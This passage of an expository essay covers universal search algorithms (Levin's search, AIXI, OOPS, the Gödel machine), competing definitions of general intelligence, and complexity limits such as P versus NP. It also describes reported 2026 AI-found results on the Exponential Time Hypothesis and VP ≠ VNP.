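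Hutter's algorithm is in a similar position because, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out, the proof system it searches can't contain a proof that the algorithm is correct. Such a proof would also show that the system is free of contradictions, and by Gödel's theorem the system can't prove that about itself. Hutter proved the algorithm correct from outside the system.

### Agents in an unknown environment

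Levin's search can tolerate bad programs because they waste only time. A robot can't try out behaviours in this way because, as Schmidhuber (2009) notes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, finding out how good one behaviour is may take the robot's whole life.

An agent also has to predict. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the example of someone who may open one of two boxes on each turn. On turn n, the left box contains 100n francs and the right box contains 2ⁿ. The left box holds more for the first nine turns, so a search for the policy that has worked best so far will choose to open the left box. But on the tenth turn, the right box holds 1,024 francs and the left box 1,000. A good learner would work out the rule behind the amounts and switch to the right box.

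*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an ideal agent for such cases, called AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Its goal is to maximise its total reward over its lifetime. It considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, and rules out those that don't match what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, the same number that sets a program's share of time in Levin's search. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. After the observations 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, most of the weight is on short programs that continue to alternate, but longer programs that will break the pattern keep a little.

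AIXI assumes only that the environment follows some computable rule, which may involve chance. Hutter argues that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but this claim is about how well it uses data, not how fast it runs. He says it could learn to read RSA-encrypted messages from very little information, because the rule for decoding them is short. Applying that rule means factoring a huge number, but the theory places no limit on computing time.

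No computer can run AIXI. To find out which programs agree with its observations, it would have to determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print anything, which is the halting problem again.

Hutter therefore also describes a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must propose an action and estimate how much reward it will collect from then on. Before acting, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate this reward. In each cycle it runs all of these and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program could be selected because it overestimated its reward.

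AIXItl does at least as well, judged by these estimates, as any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. With 100-bit programs and a million steps for each, the computer from the earlier example would need up to 40 billion years to choose one action. The search through proofs comes before that, and Hutter expects it to take much longer.

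Another weakness of AIXItl is that it never uses a program that acts well but whose estimates can't be justified. It may also switch from one program to another in the middle of a plan, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess. He concludes that, to reduce the computing time in practice, "one should provide special-purpose algorithms (methods) from the very beginning".

### Reusing earlier solutions

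Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm treat each new problem as if it were the first. Chedid recalls a 1985 proposal by Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI builds on. Solomonoff proposed that a machine could store its solutions and write new programs partly as references to old ones. The new programs would then be shorter, and each bit saved halves the search.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, by Schmidhuber, describes a search of this kind, called OOPS. It uses a programming language in which each instruction has a probability. A program's share of time is the product of its instructions' probabilities, instead of 2⁻ˡ. When OOPS solves a task, it stores the program permanently. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs, which may call, copy or edit any stored program. A program can also change the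 probabilities of the instructions that follow it, so a good beginning can redirect the rest of the search.

Schmidhuber shows in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* that OOPS takes at most only about eight times as long as a search that divided its time perfectly according to the same probabilities. Splitting the time in half, doubling the time limits, and undoing the changes that failed programs make to memory each account for a factor of two.

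Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. In a week on an ordinary personal computer, it solved the puzzle for no more than three discs. He then started it on easier tasks, printing n 1s followed by n 2s for each n up to 30. In about seven hours, OOPS found a short program that calls itself and works for every n. It then returned to the Towers of Hanoi, where it solved one disc almost immediately and two discs after more than a day. About three days into the experiment, it had a program for three discs that also worked for any number. A day later, it had run that program on every case up to 30 discs.

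The program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the stored program for 1s and 2s. The other seven solve the puzzle and include several of those instructions. Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier tasks made the search about a thousand times faster, so that it took days instead of years.

This is a single success, and much of the knowledge came from Schmidhuber. He supplied an instruction for moving a disc, represented the pegs as numbers, raised the starting probabilities of the instructions he expected to be useful, and picked a training task that, like the puzzle, needs a program that calls itself. He calculates that OOPS could have solved the ten-disc puzzle in under an hour without any training if the language had contained only the seven essential instructions, though that language would no longer be universal.

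Stored solutions also help only with the part of a new solution that resembles them. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits set by physics, might take less than a minute to find a program with 200 new bits and a running time of 10²⁰ steps. He expects programs with 300 new bits to stay out of reach for centuries.

### A machine that rewrites itself

OOPS can adjust its probabilities but not its basic procedure. The Gödel machine, another of Schmidhuber's designs, can rewrite any part of its software. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs use axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the machine's own code, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now will bring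 more reward than keeping the old code and continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace even the proof searcher.

The proof only has to show that the new code is an improvement, not that it is perfect. In Schmidhuber's example, the fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is better than going hungry.

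Schmidhuber puts the slowdown in Levin's and Hutter's methods at typically more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and neither method can reduce its own slowdown. A Gödel machine could, if it found a proof that some change would help. But its designers have to choose how it searches for its first proof. Schmidhuber describes a version of Levin's search, though he says other methods are possible, and with that version the search for the first improvement may be just as slow. The machine also has to reject any change that it can't prove would help, even though some of those changes would work.

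Recent systems named after the Gödel machine don't require proof that a change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes AI coding agents that rewrite their own code and build up an archive of variants, although the procedure that manages the archive is fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that this system tests its changes instead of proving that they help. The system in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accepts a change when the statistical evidence for it is strong enough, which leaves some risk of making things worse. Schmidhuber's guarantee that each switch is the best available doesn't apply to either system.

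### What step 1 covers, and its price

Step 1 of the argument is that one procedure solves every problem of a certain kind in finite time. This is true of all checkable problems, if "solves" means finding an answer whenever one exists. It is also true of formally specified problems without a quick check, if some program for them has a proof of correctness and a time bound. For agents in an unknown environment, only a weaker result holds, because it compares AIXItl only with programs that can prove their own estimates.

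The search is slowed by a factor that doubles with every bit of the program or proof it has to find. A one-kilobyte program, which is small for ordinary software, has 8,000 bits, and 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Schmidhuber quotes Levin himself as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite".

The slowdown is small when there are few candidates. Schmidhuber mentions that programmers who can't tell which of two standard search methods will suit a problem can run both side by side, which takes at most about twice as long as running the better one alone. Universal search is so slow because its candidates include every possible program.

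## Whether a brain or an AI model is general in this sense

Step 2 of the argument is that a sufficiently general AI can carry out a universal procedure such as Levin's search. Whether a brain or an AI model can do so depends partly on what "general" means. Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and a system can be general in one sense but not in another. "General" can mean scoring well across all computable environments, being able to learn anything computable given enough time and memory, picking up new skills efficiently, or having abilities as broad as a person's.

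### The universal intelligence measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a formula for performance across all computable environments in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a computable rule, possibly involving chance, that produces the agent's observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

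In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will do better. The agent isn't told whether the coins are fair, so a high score requires learning.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter want the score to reward agents that predict 10, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

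Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment and so has a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

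AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter weren't sure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain processes information from the senses, which makes it "quite specialised".

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition and proposes an approximate version for testing real agents. Like the theory of AIXI, the formula does not account for computing time, so even an exact score would not show what the agent could do in an hour.

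### Learning anything, learning efficiently, and matching people

According to The Decoder, Demis Hassabis calls a system "general" if it is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". Whether any system meets this standard depends on what counts as learning.

No system is general in this sense if it has to learn from data alone. Let L be any program that reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and always gives a prediction for the next digit. A second program can generate a sequence by running L on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of each prediction. The sequence is therefore computable, but L gets every digit wrong. Another learner might predict this sequence correctly, but the same method produces a different sequence that this learner gets wrong at every digit.

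Learning from instructions is much easier. Someone who knows the rule behind the sequence can follow it to work out every digit. A system can therefore meet Hassabis's standard if a teacher is allowed to supply the program, but not if the system must discover everything itself.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. A large enough table listing the correct action for each situation could play any given video game well without being able to learn anything else.

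Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet instead measures how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks, allowing for how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. On this view, generality comes in degrees. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, measures part of it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that the player faces an unfamiliar game without being told its rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number that people needed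 on their first attempt.

Some definitions mix these ideas. *What General Intelligence Requires* presents its definition as Legg and Hutter's, refined by Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, but allows the system "sufficient time". With no limit on time, even an extremely slow learner qualifies, so the definition no longer depends on the efficiency that Chollet wanted to measure.

Finally, a system can be general by having the breadth of a human being. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, vision, working memory and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Several generations of models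 have come out since.

### LeCun, Hassabis and Magnus Carlsen

Yann LeCun has long objected to calling human intelligence general. In a 2024 lecture, he said that humans are "highly specialized" and that the problems we can imagine are simply the problems we can imagine (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

In an earlier interview (*Yann LeCun*, AI Podcast Clips), LeCun supported the claim with a calculation about the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns to the brain. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those patterns into "yes" and "no", and a brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of them.

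The calculation is right, but it applies equally to every physical computer. Almost all of those ways of sorting need a description about as long as a table with 2^1,000,000 entries, which is too large to store anywhere in the universe. The calculation shows that no finite system can learn an arbitrary function, so it doesn't establish that people are more specialised than a laptop.

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. He said humans "suck" at chess, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to explore many possible continuations. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning. But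 he described brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines" and said that they are extremely general in that sense.

LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv answered in February 2026 that they are not confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately equivalent to Turing machines. They argue that even if this were true, a person with finite memory, time and attention could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

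Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards. A programmer can fairly easily write a program that plays far better. In their view, people call Carlsen good at chess and human intelligence general because they judge both by what humans can do.

This argument is strong on how well people play but weaker on what they could learn to do. In principle, Carlsen could follow a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper and play exactly as well as the program. If the program needs a billion operations to choose a move and Carlsen does one a second without stopping, his first move would take about 32 years. Hassabis's claim and that of Goldfeder and colleagues can both be true, because only Hassabis's allows for that wait.

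Much of the remaining dispute is about what "general" means. Hassabis doesn't claim that people come close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure. If "general" means as broad as a human being, people are general by definition, and Goldfeder and colleagues criticise this definition as circular. They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal, but a measure can be useful even if no system can reach its maximum.

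The two sides seem to have a factual disagreement about how far human learning extends beyond the tasks that shaped human evolution. Goldfeder and colleagues think people adapt superbly to tasks like these but badly to others. Hassabis points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is weak evidence of broad learning ability, since people designed it to suit human minds, but the aeroplane is better evidence because it has to obey laws of physics that people didn't design.

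Chollet had already accepted parts of both positions in 2019. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but they can't survive in most of the universe. Similarly, people can learn linear algebra but can't picture four-dimensional shapes. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a page by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. So human learning extends well beyond what evolution required, but unevenly.

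### Finite memory

A system needs unlimited memory to be a universal machine, and neither a brain nor an AI model has it. A device with N bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴺ states. It can't repeat back every string of N + 1 bits that someone reads out to it, because there are more strings than states. If it runs without randomness or new input, within 2ᴺ steps it will either stop or return to an earlier state and then loop forever.

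External storage removes this memory limit. Turing described a person computing by hand who keeps only the rules and a current "state of mind" in their head and writes everything else on paper. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than 30 rules, so anyone who can look up a rule, write a symbol and move to the next square can run any program, as long as they have enough paper. The same is true of an AI model that can read and write files.

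In principle, a person with enough paper is already universal, because they can run any program, though they would be too slow to finish most of them. Chollet says in a footnote that outside resources make people more general only gradually and never make them universal. The two claims are compatible because he uses "universality" to mean the ability to handle any task that someone could practically tackle in our universe.

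Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much outside memory can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best official score of any AI model, 7.78 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the test software. When the company changed the settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history, the model's scores tripled. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

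The next generation did much better with a simple form of memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with software that carried forward notes it had selected. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent by December, though only with a special set-up called a provider adapter. A full score means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. This is efficiency in something like Chollet's sense, but only for puzzle games, and the score is not adjusted for the model's prior training.

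### Errors in long computations

A universal machine never makes a mistake, but people and AI models do. Suppose a system gets one step in a million wrong, at random, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting through ten million steps is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1/22,000

So the system would succeed about once in 22,000 tries. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish ten million steps in a hundredth of a second. At a hundred million steps, the system's chance of success falls to about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and more paper wouldn't raise it.

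Repetition would make a computation of ten million steps more reliable. A system could divide the steps into 10,000 blocks of 1,000, run each block three times, and keep any result that appears at least twice. A single run of a block fails about one time in a thousand, but two or more of the three runs fail only about three times in a million. All 10,000 blocks therefore have about a 97 per cent chance of coming out right, though this takes three times the work. John von Neumann used a similar idea in the 1950s to show that a machine can be reliable even if its parts sometimes fail.

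This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the results are compared reliably. If an AI model has a rule wrong, it may make the same mistake all three times, and the wrong answer will win the vote. In such cases, checking the answer works better than voting, where a check is possible. For example, a model that has multiplied two long numbers can test the product by a different method and redo the calculation if the test fails.

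Universal search also has some built-in protection against errors, provided its final check is reliable. If the system makes an error while running a candidate program, the check will usually reject the bad output, so the error slows the search but doesn't produce a wrong answer. In the version that works in rounds, a good program that failed because of an error gets another chance in the next round.

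The simplest remedy is for the model to write a program for the long computation and run it on an ordinary computer, whose hardware makes errors far more rarely. If writing the program takes 1,000 steps at the same error rate, the model succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, however long the program runs.

Zeng and colleagues did something like this for ARC-AGI-3. Their software, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent with no change to the model itself. Part of the gain may come from second attempts, because Schema reran any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better score.

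The ordinary computer is then the universal machine, and the AI model is only its user. But step 2 is about what an AI system can carry out, and the system can include a computer. The model chooses the program, which the computer can't do by itself.

### Language models as universal solvers

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends Levin's result to systems of this kind. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token partly at random. It can use the text it has already written as scratch paper. In one of the paper's examples, a model looks for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. It tries a few whole numbers, finds that 2 works, divides out the factor x − 2, and gets 5 as the largest zero. The paper treats each such piece of reasoning as one of many paths the model could have taken.

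There is no obvious way to measure the running time of a system that works partly by chance. Suppose a lock has a 20-bit code, with 1,048,576 possibilities. One program tries them all. Another guesses the first ten bits at random and then tries the 1,024 ways of completing them. A successful run of the second program takes at most 1,024 steps, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds, so it has no real advantage.

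Achille and Soatto correct for this with a quantity they call proper time:

proper time = (steps on a successful path) ÷ (probability of taking that path)

If several paths succeed, Achille and Soatto use the one with the lowest value. The second program's proper time is 1,024 ÷ (1/1,024), or 1,048,576, the same as the number of codes. For a program that uses no chance, proper time is its ordinary running time. Achille and Soatto show that a search without randomness can find a solution in about twice the proper time if it can look up the probability of each step.

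For tasks with many routes to success, they also give a version that divides the length of an attempt by the chance of succeeding within that length. If one attempt in 100 succeeds within 2,000 tokens, the result is 200,000 tokens. If one in ten succeeds within 10,000 tokens, the result is 100,000, so longer attempts are worth making.

Their universal solver first writes a program and then runs it on the problem. For every program A that solves the task,

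proper time of the solver ≤ C × (proper time of A) ÷ (probability of writing A)

where C depends on A but not on the particular instance. If a program of l bits has probability 2⁻ˡ, this is Levin's bound again, apart from C. A trained language model can give useful programs a much higher probability, and Achille and Soatto go on to prove how much time past data can save.

The theorem requires that the system can run any program and that the right program has some chance of appearing. Language models normally give every possible next token a probability above zero. But some common settings rule out the least likely tokens, and a program that needs one of them will then never appear.

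Letting a model write until it finishes is not enough either, because the average running time can be infinite even if every run ends. For example, a model might have a small probability ε/2 of taking 2 unproductive steps, ε/4 of taking 4, ε/8 of taking 8, and so on. Each possibility adds ε to the average, and there are infinitely many of them. Cutting off long attempts and starting again solves this problem. Some schedules for doing so take only a logarithmic factor longer than the best cut-off, even when that cut-off is unknown. Achille and Soatto therefore say that a language model on its own is not an optimal solver, but that a model inside a suitable search procedure can be.

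This makes step 2 plausible for a language model with outside storage, protection against errors, a way to run programs and a well-designed search, but it doesn't establish that any particular model is universal by itself. Achille and Soatto note that researchers have argued both for and against current models being universal, depending on whether they count tools and external memory. Achille and Soatto also argue that a model trained on a general enough set of tasks must learn to simulate a universal machine. But no finite set of tasks can guarantee this, because a large enough table of answers would also pass.

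A universal solver can be inefficient in Chollet's sense. Achille and Soatto warn that very large models with enough computing power could behave like "savants", which find answers by brute force and learn nothing they can use on other problems.

The result also covers only checkable tasks, a restriction Achille and Soatto call "admittedly narrow". In many real problems, the system must learn from data what counts as a good answer as well as search for one. Even when a check exists, it may not test for exactly what people want. Programmers often check code by running it on a set of examples, but a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. A universal solver stops at the first program that passes, so it may return one that doesn't do what the programmer needed.

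## When a finite time is too long

Step 4 of the argument is that the time needed is usually far beyond what is available. This is clearly true of universal search, which takes twice as long for every extra bit in the program it has to find. But a particular problem may have a much faster method, so the slowness of universal search doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. Complexity theory is the study of how much time a problem requires, whatever method is used.

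### Polynomial and exponential growth

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time on inputs of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if its running time grows like 2ⁿ, or like another number above 1 raised to the power n. At a billion steps a second, the times compare as follows:

| Input size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
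|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 1 second | about 10²⁸⁴ years |

With a computer a thousand times faster, the n³ program could handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but the 2ⁿ program could handle inputs only about ten units larger.

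Theorists use polynomial time as a rough substitute for "feasible". But a polynomial-time program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless even for n = 10, while an exponential-time program that takes 1.001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000 for n = 10,000.

Physics also sets a limit that no improvement in hardware can remove. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through in a second, so a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if all its mass were available as energy. Seth Lloyd's *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) applies the same limit to everything in the observable universe over its whole history and gets about 10¹²⁰ operations.

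Fifty typed characters take up 400 bits, and there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, strings of that length. A computer made from the entire universe, testing one string per operation since the Big Bang, would not have finished checking them all. A quantum computer would raise the limit to about 800 bits, because Grover's algorithm can search N candidates in roughly √N steps, and no quantum method can do much better by blind search.

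Lloyd's limit rules out trying every candidate. To show that a problem is infeasible, one would also have to rule out every cleverer method.

### P, NP and the hardest problems in NP

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" answer has fairly short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

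Another example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, but checking any one is quick.

3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a polynomial-time program can translate any other NP problem into it. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook published the first result of this kind in 1971, and Levin independently found similar results in the paper that introduced universal search. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems are now known to be equivalent in this way, including colouring a map with three colours and finding a short tour through a list of cities.

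### What is proved and what is not

Some solvable problems provably need exponential time. One is deciding whether a program of n characters, given its own text as input, stops within 2ⁿ steps. Adding a step counter to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable shows that no method can always be much faster than running the program for 2ⁿ steps. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It establishes that programs with substantially more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less.

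Chess is a more natural example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to translate any yes-or-no problem solvable in exponential time into a position in chess on an n × n board, with more pieces on larger boards. White can force a win from that position exactly when the answer is "yes". The translation takes polynomial time, so the time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time program can judge all such positions correctly.

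No AI system, however intelligent, can avoid this result. But the theorem is about judging every position perfectly on ever larger boards. It does not apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, where a finite table could in principle hold the best move for every position, or to playing well without playing perfectly. Chess programs beat every human player, although nobody has worked out how a perfectly played game would end.

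No one has proved that NP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Nearly all complexity theorists believe they cannot, and so that P and NP are different, but mainly because decades of searching have failed to find a polynomial-time solution.

The hardness of planning is also partly a conjecture. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander studied worlds made up of true-or-false facts. Each action has preconditions and changes some of the facts, and the planner must find a series of actions that leads to a goal. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a program can solve with polynomial memory. This is true even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

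Planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. A counter made of n switches has to pass through all 2ⁿ settings on its way from all off to all on. PSPACE includes all of NP, so planning is at least as hard as 3-SAT, apart from the time needed to translate 3-SAT into planning. But nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so planning could also have a polynomial-time method.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

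Programs can already solve 3-SAT faster than by trying all 2ⁿ settings. A condition on three variables rules out one of their eight combinations, so a program can pick a condition, try the other seven, simplify the formula after each, and repeat. This takes at most about 7^(n/3), or 1.91ⁿ, steps. By August 2026 the best proven bound was about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems. That is still exponential, and at that rate a formula with a little over 1,000 variables would use up Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations.

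In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that improvements like these have a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, covers conditions on k variables instead of three. Under SETH, the base of the exponential approaches 2 as k grows.

Both are false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a method for 3-SAT that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. The method can also count the solutions. Both results have Lean proofs, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass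 have since found an elementary 18-page proof.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound, which applies to any fixed k. Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps is

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where O hides a constant. The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero, but the shrinking is extraordinarily slow. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the fraction is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.5 for 10⁷⁷ variables. The older bound of 1.307ⁿ corresponds to a fraction of 0.39. On these assumptions, the new bound becomes the better one only at about 10¹⁶⁸ variables, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

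In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the real algorithm's settings that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the refutation doesn't help at practical sizes.

It does matter for arguments about what is impossible. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger. Among the conclusions Fortnow lists is that the obvious way to find k mutual friends among n people, which takes about n^k steps, is close to the best possible. He points out that such conclusions may still be true, but ETH no longer justifies them.

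One of the arguments that lost support concerns language models. Attention is the operation in which a model compares each token of a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that this quadratic growth is unavoidable if SETH is true. Because SETH is false, the proof, though valid, no longer shows that the growth is unavoidable. However, the refutation of SETH doesn't provide a faster form of attention.

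The claim that any AI would need exponential time for every NP-complete problem has also failed, since 3-SAT is a counterexample. Solving 3-SAT faster changes less for other problems. Fortnow notes that the best methods for finding the shortest tour of n cities still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT might require a variable for each city in each position on the tour, which already makes n² variables. A 3-SAT method whose running time is subexponential in n² can therefore still take more than 2ⁿ steps.

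### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implies that P and NP are different. They could still be different if ETH is false, because a running time of 2^o(n) can grow faster than any polynomial.

The refutation does weaken the argument that a method probably doesn't exist because nobody has found it. People believed ETH for 27 years largely because nobody had found a much better method for 3-SAT, and they believe that P and NP differ for a similar reason. Other long-standing bounds fell in the same month. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) lists among OpenAI's results a way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n^2.81 for the method in Hutter's example. He also notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought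 P versus NP closer to a solution.

A result from November suggests the opposite. The permanent of an n × n table is the sum of all products of n numbers that include one number from each row and each column. If a particular half of those products get a minus sign, the sum is the determinant, which is quick to compute. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed quickly using only addition and multiplication. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

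Anthropic has proved the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c above zero, which grows faster than any polynomial. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound on the same day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Aaronson adds that experts had seen the conjecture as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But the proof covers only programs that add and multiply. An ordinary program can also inspect a number's digits and choose what to do next, and nobody has ruled out that these extra abilities make the permanent easy to compute.

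Experts disagree about how soon the P versus NP question will be settled. Fortnow tells anyone expecting AI to settle it soon, "don't hold your breath". Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

If P and NP differ, no general system or specialised module can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Domain knowledge could then help only with solving some instances or finding inexact solutions.

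### Hard problems with easy instances

Complexity classes describe the worst case. A problem counts as hard if every program is slow on some instances, even if those instances almost never arise.

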